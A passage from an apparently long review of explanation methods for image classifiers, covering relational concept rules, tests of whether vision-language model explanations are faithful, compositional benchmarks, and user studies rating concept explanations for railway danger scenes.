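One of CoReX's rules for "female" requires the eyes to be above a smiling mouth, to use Finzel and colleagues' names for the concepts. It covers 169 of the 215 photographs that the network classified as female. Men's eyes are above their mouths too, so this relation can't separate the classes in upright photographs. The rule probably works because the "smiling mouth" concept is relevant more often in photographs classified as female. The relation "above" describes the face correctly but doesn't help explain why the network classified it as female.

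The tissue classifier provides stronger evidence, because its structure limits how it can use positions. Like most modern networks, ResNet50 averages each filter over the whole picture just before its last layer, and CoReX examines the layer right before this averaging. Moving a filter's activity from the top left to the bottom right therefore doesn't change the class score. Yet CoReX explains 213 of 250 cancerous images by saying that one concept is at the bottom right of another. The rules together agree with the network on every image, but the network can't have used this relation after the layer in which CoReX found the two concepts. Earlier layers may have used the arrangement of smaller details, but that is a different relation from the one in the explanation. Another rule covers 197 of these images by the presence of a single concept alone.

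Different rules can also fit the same network equally well. In the photographs of people, one rule relied on an artefact at the edge of the picture. When Finzel and colleagues prohibited Aleph from using that concept, it found other rules that covered all but one of the same photographs. The network hadn't changed, so agreement with its answers can't determine which set of rules describes its computation.

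### Mirrored teapots and rearranged animals

Mirroring a photograph is a simple way to test the teapot rule, because it moves the spout to the other side of the handle and leaves both parts intact without any repainting. If the network still classifies the image as a teapot, that classification doesn't depend on the spout being on the right. The network in the bird study was trained on mirrored copies with unchanged labels, which encourages it to ignore the difference between left and right. A rule containing "left of" would be a poor explanation of such a network, even if it fitted the photographs well.

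Mirroring leaves the spout and handle on opposite sides, and the network may depend on that arrangement. Testing this would require moving the spout, for instance to directly above the handle, and checking separately how the network reacts to the repainting.

The rearranged faces need another test. Both classes contain the same parts, and VGG16 distinguishes them almost perfectly, so it must use the parts' positions somehow. But it could just be detecting whether there is a mouth near the bottom of the picture. Shifting the whole face within the frame would change the position of every part while keeping all the relations between them. If the network's classification changed, it would be relying at least partly on positions in the frame. Finzel and colleagues report none of these tests.

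Doshi, Konkle and colleagues did rearrange parts, and on a larger scale, in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). They used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures from nine kinds of animal. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model gets a point only if it recognises both animals. A model that ignored the arrangement would give both pictures the same answer, so it would never score. Random guessing would succeed for about 1% of pairs.

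| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Both animals recognised |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet33, which only sees small patches | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | – | 16.7% |
| vision transformer trained on class labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP, trained on images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The label-trained transformer and SigLIP are about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but SigLIP recognises more than three times as many pairs. So high accuracy is not evidence that a classifier uses the arrangement of parts.

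A model that uses arrangement might still score low, because the pictures look like paintings in black on grey and the model may have trouble with that style. However, Doshi and colleagues also compared the models' features. In ResNet-50, even in the last layer, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar features than two pictures of the same animal made of different pieces. In one of the best models, the shared pieces no longer made any difference by the last layer.

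These results make relational explanations more plausible for some networks than for others, and the two that CoReX explains are older convolutional networks. But the results don't rule out such explanations for a particular task, since VGG16 did learn to tell natural faces from rearranged ones. The test shows only that the arrangement matters. It doesn't identify a relation, such as "right of", that an explanation could include.

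### Classifiers with relations built in

If a classifier calculates with relations, they don't have to be inferred from its outputs. Several recent models aim for this, but they define relations differently. In *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the concepts form a graph whose connections represent how strongly two concepts depend on each other. A connection might link "yellow belly" with "yellow breast", which describes birds in general, not where anything is in the photograph. *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) lets a concept involve several entities. In the paper's example, the model predicts Bart Simpson's citizenship from Homer's citizenship and the fact that Homer is his parent. The model in *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) also reasons over a graph of concepts, but the explanation the paper describes consists of the concepts that mattered, how much each mattered and the patches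 where they appear.

*ProtoArgNet* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2025) makes the positions of parts central to classification. Its classifier compares every position in a picture with 1,024 prototypes, which are typical parts taken from training pictures. It keeps only the best position for each prototype and the strongest prototype at each position. From these it computes a map for each class and sums the map's values to get the class score. The user sees which regions of the picture support the class and which count against it.

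Ayoobi and colleagues tested ProtoArgNet on 3 × 3 grids of circles, triangles and squares. A picture belongs to class 1 if at least one row has a triangle at one end and a circle at the other, and to class 0 otherwise. ProtoArgNet classified 99.8% of the pictures correctly, while eight other classifiers based on parts reached about 50%, as expected by chance. The researchers attribute the difference to ProtoArgNet's ability to relate the positions of parts to each other.

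However, their formulas combine prototypes only within a single position and then add up the positions. This isn't enough to solve the task if the value at each position depends only on the shape there. Take four pictures with a triangle in the left column, a circle in the right column and squares everywhere else:

| Picture | Row of the triangle | Row of the circle | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | top | top | 1 |
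| B | middle | middle | 1 |
| C | top | middle | 0 |
| D | middle | top | 0 |

Together, A and B contain the same shapes in the same places as C and D, so

score(A) + score(B) = score(C) + score(D)

But to classify all four correctly, the model would have to score A and B above some threshold and C and D below it, which is impossible if the sums are equal. The features at a single position must therefore contain information about shapes elsewhere. ProtoArgNet gets its features from a ResNet-50, whose late features can contain this information because they depend on much of the picture. A highlighted triangle may then also reflect the circle at the other end of the row. The classifier responds to the shapes being in the same row, but the explanation only highlights regions, so the reader has to work out that relation.

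In *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026) learn logical rules directly from pictures. The rules are themselves the classifier, so there is no other network for them to misrepresent. The method groups similar objects and learns rules whose relations are unnamed placeholders. A multimodal language model then names each relation based on the objects that the rule connects. Gao and colleagues report strong results on Kandinsky patterns, which are generated pictures of simple shapes. As with discovered concepts, though, good classification doesn't show that the names are right.

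## Explanations written in words by vision-language models

A vision-language model can describe relations between objects, such as a man riding a bicycle, which a list of objects cannot express. The description can be wrong, for example if the man is only standing next to the bicycle. To judge such an explanation, a reader needs to know whether the photograph shows the relation and whether the model used it to choose the class.

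### How a model writes a label and its reasons

A vision-language model computes features for the patches of a photograph and converts them into the same kind of numbers that represent words. A language model receives these numbers with the question and writes its answer one piece of text at a time, basing each piece on the image, the question and everything it has already written. It classifies the photograph by writing the name of one of the classes in the question. It writes its reasons the same way, so they don't necessarily describe how it chose the class.

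The order of the two matters. Let x be the image, y the label and e the explanation. The probability of the whole answer is

label first: P(y | x) × P(e | x, y)

explanation first: P(e | x) × P(y | x, e)

An explanation written after the label cannot have influenced it, although it may still describe the reasons for the label correctly. When the model writes the explanation first, that text can affect the label, but the label may still depend on the image alone.

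### One sentence, claim by claim

Suppose a photograph shows a man in a blue helmet riding a bicycle. A van is parked a few metres behind him, so his shoulder overlaps it in the picture. A model that has to choose between "driver" and "pedestrian" outputs "Driver, because a man in a red helmet is riding a bicycle and leaning against a van."

| Claim | True of the image? | Used by the model? |
|---|---|---|
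| there is a man, a bicycle and a van | yes | unknown |
| the helmet is red | no, it is blue | unknown |
| the man is riding the bicycle | yes | perhaps not, if a helmet was enough |
| the man is leaning against the van | no, the van is behind him | unknown |

The middle column can be filled in by looking at the photograph, but the last one requires editing it, as with the earlier cyclist. If the model still outputs "driver" when the man stands beside the bicycle with his helmet on, but "pedestrian" when he rides without it, the helmet determined the answer. The false claims may also have affected the answer, for instance if the model treated the overlap with the van as contact.

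### Scores for omission and invention

In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested how closely written explanations match the image. They used the models Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout. In each trial, a model saw two to four classes, with one or five labelled examples of each, and then classified a new picture. The pictures showed flowers, pets, textures or everyday objects.

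The researchers compared five prompts. One asked only for the class. The other four also asked for a brief explanation, a minimal list of visible features, a set of if-then rules, or statements in description logic, a formal language whose conclusions a computer can check. In these four, the explanation came before the class.

Another model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, graded the 4,608 explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. The omission score, called "textual groundedness", is 5 if the explanation mentions every relevant object, attribute and spatial relation, 4 if it leaves out one and 3 if it leaves out a few. The invention score, called "hallucination free", is 5 if everything in the explanation is visible, 4 if one thing is not and 3 if a few things are not. The sentence about the cyclist has two false claims, so it would get about a 3 for invention.

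| Prompt | Correct class | Omission score | Invention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| class only | 93.8% | – | – |
| brief explanation | 93.6% | 3.62 | 4.46 |
| list of features | 93.1% | 3.62 | 4.81 |
| if-then rules | 92.3% | 3.70 | 4.77 |
| description logic | 90.1% | 2.31 | 4.40 |

The models left out much more than they invented, but the prompts called for brevity. The feature prompt even specified the smallest set of features that would support the classification, so a model that followed it perfectly would lose points for omission.

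A high invention score can also mean that an explanation contains very little. With description logic, Qwen3 VL got 1.06 for omission, almost the lowest possible score, but 4.16 for invention. Its score for specific detail was 1.09, so it seems to have written formulas with hardly any visual content.

Lists of features contained fewer invented details than full sentences, which is plausible because a sentence usually makes more claims. However, the grader may have exaggerated the difference, because it was given the picture to be classified but not the labelled examples, and so could not check a statement such as "this flower has broader petals than the others".

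Three researchers checked the grader by scoring 192 of the explanations themselves, with two researchers scoring each explanation. The grader's scores had a rank correlation with the human averages of 0.74 for omissions but only 0.38 for inventions. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the low figure to most explanations scoring near 5, which leaves little to rank. That is probably part of the reason, but the grader is still a poor guide to which explanations contain inventions.

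The title's claim that explaining is harder than predicting also depends largely on one model's results. Qwen3 VL's accuracy fell from 95.1% with the class-only prompt to 83.0% with description logic. The other three models' average fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%, and asking for a brief explanation in ordinary language barely lowered accuracy.

The study provides little evidence about relations. Its omission score combines them with objects and attributes in a single number, and most of the pictures show one flower, one animal, one object or a texture, so there are few relations between objects to mention. None of the nine scores measures whether the model used what it wrote in classifying the image. A model could identify a flower correctly but report the wrong number of petals, as Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues observed, and the scores would not show whether the petals had affected the identification.

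### Testing an explanation by editing the image

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, treat an explanation as a prediction about the model. If a model answers "rugby" because the ball is oval, a round ball should change its answer. Their test has four stages:

1. Ask the model a question about a picture, then ask it to explain its answer.
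2. Have a language model extract a visual concept from the explanation.
3. Have an image editor change that concept and leave the rest of the picture alone.
4. Ask the model the same question about the edited picture and check whether its answer and explanation have changed accordingly.

A language model gives the new answer 1 point if it is consistent with the edit and 0 if not, and scores the new explanation the same way. The final score is the product of the two, so the vision-language model passes only if both are consistent. In one test, the editor replaced the rugby ball with a football. The vision-language model still answered "rugby" and wrote that the ball was oval, so it scored 0.

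Ding and colleagues used 120 pictures with questions that require general knowledge, such as which decade a photograph is from. They made one edit per picture.

| Model | Answer consistent | Explanation consistent | Both consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 59.9% | 50.3% | 43.5% |
| Pixtral 12B | 60.5% | 62.2% | 50.4% |
| InternVL3 14B | 60.4% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 65.8% | 62.6% | 55.9% |
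| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.2% | 74.3% | 67.4% |

Gemini's explanation reflected the edit but its answer did not in about 7% of cases (74.3 − 67.4). Only the answer reflected the edit in about 4%, and neither did in 22%.

These failures have several possible causes. The model may not have used the concept it named, or may have used it along with others. A rugby match with a round ball still has rugby posts and rugby shirts, so a model that used all of these could reasonably keep its answer. The model was prompted for the most important feature, which need not be the only one that matters. The model may also have failed to detect the edit. In that case its new explanation is false of the new image, but its original explanation may still have correctly explained its original answer.

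The image editor can fail too. The checking model's instructions include the two answers, the two explanations and the editing instruction, but neither picture. If the editor had left the oval ball in place, a model that correctly reported an oval ball would still score 0.

The scores depend considerably on which language model extracts the concepts and checks the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67.4% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did this, but 55.5% when Qwen3-235B did, which is about the same as InternVL3's score in the table. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead may therefore be partly due to being checked by a model from the same family.

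The method does not test relations directly, because the extracted concept is always an object or an attribute of an object. One sample instruction replaces the stethoscope around a man's neck with headphones, which changes the object but keeps the relation "around his neck". For the cyclist, the test might recolour the helmet or replace the bicycle, but it would not move the man off the bicycle. Replacing the bicycle could change the answer, and the explanation would then pass, even if the answer depended only on there being a bicycle somewhere in the picture.

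The four stages would work for relations if the extraction step also returned claims such as "man riding bicycle" and the editor changed only the arrangement. The result would still be hard to interpret if the model could not distinguish the original arrangement from the edited one.

### The "bag of words" finding of 2022

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models can distinguish relations between objects. Each model received a picture with two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The captions contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order can only guess which one fits the picture. The test had 23,937 such cases covering 48 relations.

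CLIP chose the right caption for 56% of spatial relations and 61% of verbs, averaged over the relations. BLIP, another image-text model, reached 66% for spatial relations and 56% for verbs, and gave a probability of 81% to the caption in which the grass is eating.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace this to the way such models learn from captions. If only one caption in the comparison mentions both a horse and grass, a model can match it to the picture from those two nouns, without using word order. Consistent with this, most models matched pictures and captions almost as well after the researchers shuffled the words or rearranged pieces of the pictures. When the researchers retrained CLIP with shuffled captions as wrong answers, so that it had to use word order, its results improved significantly.

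Later work has raised the scores further. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports a gain of 14.4% over CLIP on the relation test and 21.9% on a related test of word order. But a model can partly solve such tests without using the image, because some of the wrong captions describe implausible events, such as grass eating a horse.

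### Where image-text models stand now

Widely used image-text models still have this problem. Garg and Shani (2026) repeated the relation test in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*. Two versions of CLIP scored 51.8% and 53.3%, and SigLIP, a similar model, scored 46.3%. SigLIP scored much higher, at 70.6%, on a test in which the wrong caption contains a different relation instead of swapped objects.

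Garg and Shani also looked for where CLIP loses the relation. They changed one relation in a caption, for example from "on" to "beneath", and trained a simple classifier to identify the new relation from CLIP's numbers. The classifier was right 99% of the time when it used the numbers for the relation word itself, but only 13% of the time when it used the embedding of the whole caption. Guessing would give 6%, and using counts of each word in the caption gave 43%. Some of the loss is due to caption length, since the captions had up to five sentences. With a single sentence, accuracy was 55% from the embedding and 100% from word counts.

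These experiments changed only the text, but Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, also changed the picture. They started from 80 generated scenes and made 1,776 edited versions, each with one difference, such as a new colour or a moved object. The edits changed only 8% of the pixels on average. A model is given two pictures and their two captions, and it passes if it scores both correct pairs higher than both wrong pairs. A model that scored pairs at random would pass one time in six.

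None of 22 image-text models did better than that, and the best reached 13.9%. They did best on colour changes, where they passed between 17% and 52% of the time. None of the 14 models with detailed results passed more than 1% of the time on changes in spatial relations.

Results this far below chance suggest that the models prefer some captions whatever the picture shows. On an earlier test, Delisle and Perona found that CLIP recognised "on" 92.2% of the time but "under" only 22.3% of the time. Invented scores for a cup and a table show how this leads to failure:

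| Picture | "cup on table" | "cup under table" |
|---|---|---|
| cup on the table | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| cup under the table | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The model chooses "on" for both pictures, so it fails under the usual scoring. But it prefers "on" less strongly when the cup is under the table, so the scores do contain some information about the relation. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) argues that the usual scoring understates what models can do, and compares complete pairings instead. Here the correct pairing totals 0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58 and the wrong one totals 0.27 + 0.29 = 0.56, so the model would pass.

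This is a fair point about the models' abilities, but it does not help someone who wants to explain a single photograph. Without a second picture to cancel out the bias toward "on", a concept score for "cup under table" would still mislead.

### Where vision-language models stand now

Models that write text keep the features of many patches, and the best of them do better than models that condense the picture into one embedding. Delisle and Perona tested three such text-writing models on a sample of 200 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 12% and 13%. Some errors came from the order of the pictures rather than their content. Gemini picked the right picture 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders. The sample covers all kinds of edits, so these results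 don't show how well the models recognise relations specifically.

Winoground, an older test, also pairs two pictures with two captions that use the same words in different orders (*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, 2025). In *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026), an open vision-language model passed 66.0% of it with help from scene graphs. Winoground tests relations less strictly, because its paired pictures are separate photographs that differ in many other ways.

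*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested more recent models on relations in three-dimensional scenes. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash judged statements about coloured shapes, such as whether a cube would fit through the gap between two other objects. Dan chose the scenes so that a simple reading of the flat picture would be right exactly half the time. In one scene, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap only 60, but the cube is closer to the camera. Measured on the ground, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube would fit. All three models answered that it would not.

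Overall, the models were right 76% to 86% of the time. Their accuracy was 18 to 37 percentage points higher when the flat picture suggested the right answer than when it suggested the wrong one. Some of this gap arises because the misleading scenes for "touching" hide the point of contact and those for "between" include many borderline cases. Without these two relations, the gap was 7 to 29 points. These results are for low reasoning effort, and with high effort GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading "fits" questions rose from 33% to 57%.

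When Dan gave the models the objects' coordinates and a definition of each relation instead of a picture, they answered at least 99% of the questions correctly. The models can therefore work out which object stands in which relation to which other, so they are not bags of words. They have difficulty recovering the layout of a scene from a picture.

In randomly arranged scenes, judging from the flat picture gives the right answer for 82% to 99% of statements about size, contact, fit and whether one object is between others. It fails in cases like the cyclist's, where a shoulder overlaps a van several metres behind it. Photographs can mislead the models too. On an existing collection of questions about photographs, their accuracy was 10 to 22 points lower when the more distant object was lower in the frame.

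## Railway scenes: how people judge an explanation that drops a relation

A sentence such as "the man is walking on the tracks" states a relation directly. An explanation made of image snippets can only convey that relation by showing it in every snippet, and the reader has to notice that it recurs. Two experiments at TUD Dresden University of Technology tested how people react when the snippets no longer show the relation.

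Both experiments used photographs of people near railway tracks. Participants believed an AI had labelled each photograph "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and they saw five similar images that supposedly showed what the AI had based its label on. The researchers had chosen the labels and images by hand, without using a network, whereas real methods find such images by comparing a network's features.

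Suppose a photograph shows a person walking on the tracks and the AI labels it dangerous. If the snippets all show people walking, but some are next to the tracks or moving away from them, the explanation omits that the person is on the tracks, which is the reason for the label. If the snippets all show people on the tracks, but some are standing, the explanation omits the walking but still includes the reason for the label.

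### Five explanations of the same scene

In Müller's 2025 experiment, 33 participants judged 60 photographs showing people in six kinds of scene: walking towards the tracks, walking on them, looking away while close to them, walking away from them, standing on a platform, or sitting on a platform bench. Participants first decided whether the AI's label was correct. They then saw the photograph again, with the person highlighted, beside five snippets headed "Concept: This is what the AI has seen". They rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100, and typed a short name for the concept and a reason for the rating.

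Müller prepared five types of snippets for each kind of scene:

| Type of snippets | Example for a person walking on the tracks | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| precise | people walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| varied action | people on the tracks, some walking and some standing | 54.8 |
| wrong action | people standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| varied relation | people walking on the tracks, next to them, across them or away from them | 39.9 |
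| irrelevant | people in blue jeans | 31.9 |

All the differences between these means are statistically significant except the one between varied and wrong actions. Losing the relation to the tracks lowered the rating by 22.9 points compared with precise snippets, nearly three times as much as varying the action did. The participants had no railway training, but they reacted to the feature that mattered most to the danger.

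Participants gave the AI no credit for generalising. Snippets of people both walking and standing on the tracks suggest that the AI would recognise the danger whatever the person was doing there. Snippets of people only standing suggest that it mistook walking for standing. Müller had expected higher ratings for the varied actions, but participants rated the two types about equally, and both lower than the precise snippets.

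Müller notes in *The Trade-off Between Precision and Robustness in Explainable AI* that evaluations of concept-based explanations usually aim for snippets that are as coherent as possible. FaCT's consistency score, for example, is higher for more coherent snippets. But an AI that works in new situations has to ignore some differences between pictures, and snippets that reflect this will look less coherent.

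The participants' ratings are easier to defend given the heading above the snippets, "This is what the AI has seen." Someone who reads that beside a photograph of a person walking will take the snippets as a description of the photograph. As a description, snippets of people standing are wrong, and a mixture of walking and standing is vague. Only someone who treats the snippets as evidence about the model would have reason to prefer the mixture.

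The action also affects the danger more in some scenes than in others. For a person looking away while close to the tracks, the wrong-action snippets showed people looking at the train, who are presumably in less danger. For a person walking away from the tracks, the snippets showed people standing close to the tracks. Participants had good reason to object to these changes. Müller averaged the ratings over all six kinds of scene, so we can't tell from the means whether people were more tolerant where the action made no difference to the danger.

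### What people thought the snippets had in common

When the relation varied, the only constant feature was the action, so the correct name for the example in the table would be "walking". But only 37.1% of the names that participants gave to such snippets mentioned an action, while 87.1% mentioned a relation to the tracks. For precise snippets, 93.8% of the names mentioned a relation, which is not significantly higher.

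Some of these names may have been as general as "people near tracks", which would fairly describe snippets showing people on, beside and close to the tracks. Others may have included the relation that was missing from the snippets. Either way, most participants didn't name what all five snippets shared. They did notice that something was wrong, as their sharply lower ratings show. A developer who collected only the names, as in the last step of ACE and CRAFT, could have overlooked the missing relation.

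The irrelevant snippets shared only an item of clothing or an accessory, such as an umbrella, so they should have been easier to name. But only 41.9% of the names mentioned such a surface feature. Some participants just wrote "person" or "man". Two others always named the classified photograph instead of the snippets, and Müller excluded them from this analysis.

When participants explained their ratings, they mentioned the relation to the tracks in 12.9% of cases and the action in 4.5%. They sometimes complained that the snippets were too imprecise or too different from one another, but nobody complained that they were too precise. Some objected when the photograph showed a man and the snippets included women, children or workers. Müller hadn't intended this variation as a flaw, and it occurred even in the precise snippets.

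### Agreement with the label mattered more than the explanation

Participants were rating the AI's performance, so their opinion of its label affected the result:

| Type of snippets | Agreed with "dangerous" | Agreed with "not dangerous" | Disagreed with "dangerous" | Disagreed with "not dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| precise | 90.8 | 86.5 | 40.7 | 33.1 |
| varied action | 78.5 | 76.3 | 38.5 | 25.7 |
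| wrong action | 81.3 | 74.7 | 37.4 | 33.1 |
| varied relation | 65.9 | 48.9 | 21.7 | 23.0 |
| irrelevant | 44.3 | 50.5 | 18.3 | 14.4 |

Participants gave a higher rating to a label they agreed with when the AI explained it by clothing than to a label they disagreed with when the snippets matched the photograph precisely. The overall means weight all four columns equally, so the 62.8 for precise snippets averages ratings near 90 with ratings below 41 and doesn't describe a typical response.

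Explanations with a varied relation scored clearly higher than irrelevant snippets when participants agreed that a scene was dangerous (65.9 against 44.3), but no higher when they agreed that it was not dangerous (48.9 against 50.5). A likely reason is that varied snippets suggest a more serious error when the label is "not dangerous". If the AI gives that label to a photograph of someone walking away from the tracks, snippets of people walking on the tracks suggest that it would call those people safe too. With the label "dangerous", varied snippets suggest at worst that the AI would give some false alarms. Participants commented on whether the snippets were more or less dangerous than the photograph, but Müller didn't test this interpretation.

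The explanations couldn't help anyone recognise a wrong label, because each kind of scene appeared equally often with "dangerous" and "not dangerous", and the same types of snippets accompanied both. The AI's labels were therefore no more accurate than chance. It could label a person on the tracks "not dangerous" and show five precise snippets of people on the tracks as its reason. That would mean it had recognised the situation but drawn the wrong conclusion, which is arguably more worrying than failing to recognise the tracks. When participants disagreed with a "not dangerous" label, their ratings for the first four types of snippets didn't differ significantly.

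### What a repeated feature reveals about the model

A person judging a model from its concept images has to compare the images with one another. The model probably uses a feature that is the same in all five, and probably doesn't use one that varies. Repetition is a good sign for a relevant feature, such as the distance to the tracks, but a bad sign for an irrelevant one, such as the scenery, because the model may fail when the scenery changes. If the images match the photograph in every respect, the model could depend on all of these details.

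How strongly a repetition supports this conclusion depends on how common the feature is. Suppose that a share q of the images in the dataset have the feature and that the model ignores it. If the feature is unrelated to anything the model does use, the chance that all five concept images show it is

q⁵

This is about 3% for a feature that half of the images have, so five repetitions are strong evidence. It is 59% for a feature that 90% of the images have, such as daylight, so the repetition is very weak evidence.

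Suppose also that someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model relies on the feature, and that a model relying on it would always retrieve images that show it. If all five images show the feature, this chance should rise to 89% when half of the images in the dataset have it, but only to 30% when 90% do. People therefore need to know how common the feature is in the dataset to draw the right conclusion from the five images.

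A feature can also recur because it accompanies another. If most photographs of people on the tracks come from the same level crossing, a model that responds only to the tracks will retrieve images with that crossing in the background. As with the riders and their helmets, the images alone can't show which feature the model uses.

### Four features, one of them irrelevant

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people draw this conclusion about the scene background, a feature that had nothing to do with danger in these photographs. Surroundings can be an important clue to danger for train drivers, but all of the photographs came from a railway testing facility and their backgrounds differed only superficially.

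The experiment had 59 participants and 128 trials. As before, participants first judged the AI's label and then rated how well the AI had done its job. This time the five concept images showed whole scenes. Each of four features either matched the photograph in all five images or varied, matching it in two or three. The features were the background, the person's distance to the tracks (less or more than one metre), the direction the person was facing and the person's action. Müller and Klausing used all 16 combinations.

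| Feature | Same in all five images | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants preferred the three relevant features to stay the same, and they cared most about the distance. The small difference between constant and varied backgrounds was not statistically significant. Opposite preferences can cancel out in an average, so Müller and Klausing examined each participant separately. For 40 people, the two ratings differed by less than 5 points. Another 14 preferred a constant background, and 5 preferred a varied one.

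The split between 14 and 5 is weak evidence that people lean towards constant backgrounds. If each of these 19 participants had been equally likely to lean either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The inference requires people to give a lower rating when an irrelevant feature keeps recurring, and there is much better evidence that they rarely do this.

The results for the three relevant features don't show whether people made this inference. Someone who wants a model that uses the distance to the tracks will prefer images in which that distance is constant, but so will someone who just likes images that match. The background is the only feature for which these two preferences lead to different ratings.

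The design may have made the inference harder than necessary. When the background varied, it still matched the photograph in two or three of the five images. A model that ignores a feature would be expected to retrieve about that many matches if the feature had two equally common values, such as near and far. But a dataset can contain many backgrounds, and if there were ten equally common ones, a model that ignored them would retrieve two or more matching images out of five only about 8% of the time. A very careful participant could therefore have suspected that the AI used the background in both conditions. Few people probably reasoned this way, but a comparison with backgrounds that were all different would have been clearer.

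An instruction video had also warned participants, using the example of recognising a dog, that concept images can be too similar as well as too dissimilar. It stated explicitly that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the AI will recognise other images. Müller and Klausing question whether a clearer instruction would solve the problem, because real repetitions are harder to spot. For instance, all the images might come from rural areas or show sunny weather without any scene appearing twice.

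### Whether people reward shortcuts

An overfitted model typically uses an irrelevant feature in addition to the relevant ones. For example, a danger classifier might recognise people on the tracks, but only at one familiar crossing. In shortcut learning, the model uses the irrelevant feature instead of the relevant ones, so the classifier might call everything at that crossing dangerous.

When distance, direction and action all stayed the same, keeping the background constant made no difference to the ratings. Participants therefore seemed indifferent to signs of overfitting. When the distance varied, they rated sets with a constant background significantly higher. Müller and Klausing conclude that people may even encourage shortcut learning, because they give higher ratings for a constant background when the AI seems to miss what matters.

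The more detailed results don't fully support this. A constant background is the clearest sign of a shortcut when all three relevant features vary, but in that case the preference for a constant background was not significant. It was significant in only two combinations, one where distance varied but direction and action stayed the same, and one where distance and direction varied but action stayed the same. In both, the AI still appeared to use at least one relevant feature.

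This also counts against Müller and Klausing's suggestion that people want at least something in the images to match. If they did, they should value a constant background most when nothing else matches. Müller and Klausing also suggest that people expect an explanation to work as it does between humans, who often keep irrelevant details constant so that an important difference stands out. In line with this, ratings differed more between constant and varied directions when the background was constant. But Müller and Klausing call this idea highly speculative, and it doesn't explain why the action has to stay the same.

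Some of the pattern may be due to chance. The analysis tested 31 main effects and interactions, so one or two would be expected to fall below the usual 5% significance threshold even if the features had no effect. The two most complex interactions with the background were only just below it, at 4.6% and 3.9%. The preference for a constant background when only the action matched was much more clearly significant, so it is worth testing again.

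### Judging the scene instead of the model

Müller and Klausing have a simpler explanation for why most people ignored the background. Participants were asked what the AI's images reveal about how it decides, but they may have answered the easier question of which features of the scene matter for danger. Someone answering that question will want the distance to be right and won't care about the scenery. The ratings for all four features fit this explanation, including the order of the three relevant ones.

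*How Humans Evaluate AI Systems for Person Detection in Automatic Train Operation* (2025), an earlier study by Müller, provides independent support. Müller showed participants sequences of ten images in which a simulated AI highlighted the people it had detected near railway tracks, and told them that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge risk. Participants again rated how well the AI had done its job.

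Where the missed person was standing affected the ratings most. When the person was relatively hard to see, the average rating was 36.3 if they were on the tracks right in front of the train and 81.9 if they were far away and outside its path. Whether the missed person was hard to see or in plain view made a difference of only about 13 points. Müller repeated the study twice with new participants and found similar gaps between the two positions (38.3 and 80.1 in one experiment, 44.8 and 84.9 in the other).

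Distance is not a pure measure of danger, because people who are far away are also harder to see, which makes missing them more excusable. When the missed person was in plain view, distance had no significant effect, but ratings were still lower if that person was in the train's path. This helps to rule out poor visibility as the explanation for the lower ratings. In their written reasons, participants also mentioned position more often than any other property of the scene. A few said they had penalised the AI for highlighting someone who was obviously not in danger, although its task was to highlight that person.

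It can be reasonable to treat some misses as worse than others. Missing a person in front of the train can be fatal, and a railway company would want the safety assessment of its detector to reflect that. But ratings that do this combine how often the detector fails with how serious the consequences are. A detector that misses many people on platforms might be rated higher than one that misses a single person on the tracks, even if the first is much worse at detecting people.

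Judging the scene has a similar effect in the experiments with concept images. It works well when the explanation drops something relevant, such as the relation to the tracks, because the reader knows it should be there. It fails when the model uses something irrelevant, because the reader dismisses that feature as unimportant instead of being concerned that the model uses it.

Müller considers three other reasons why people didn't value varied actions in the 2025 experiment. They may not have noticed the actions, since fewer than 40% of the concept names mentioned one, but this fits poorly with how often people complained that the snippets differed too much. They may have thought the AI's job was to find images as similar as possible, and judged it by that standard. Or they may have felt the precise snippets already contained enough variation, since these showed different people in different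 clothes.

Judging by similarity could explain why precise snippets got the highest ratings in that experiment. It fits the later experiment less well, because people who wanted maximum similarity would also have preferred constant backgrounds, and most participants didn't. Perhaps people want similarity only in features they consider at least somewhat relevant, which would include actions but not backgrounds. The ratings for actions would then be high for the same reason as those for distance, and a special preference for similarity wouldn't be needed to explain them.

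### What a rating leaves out

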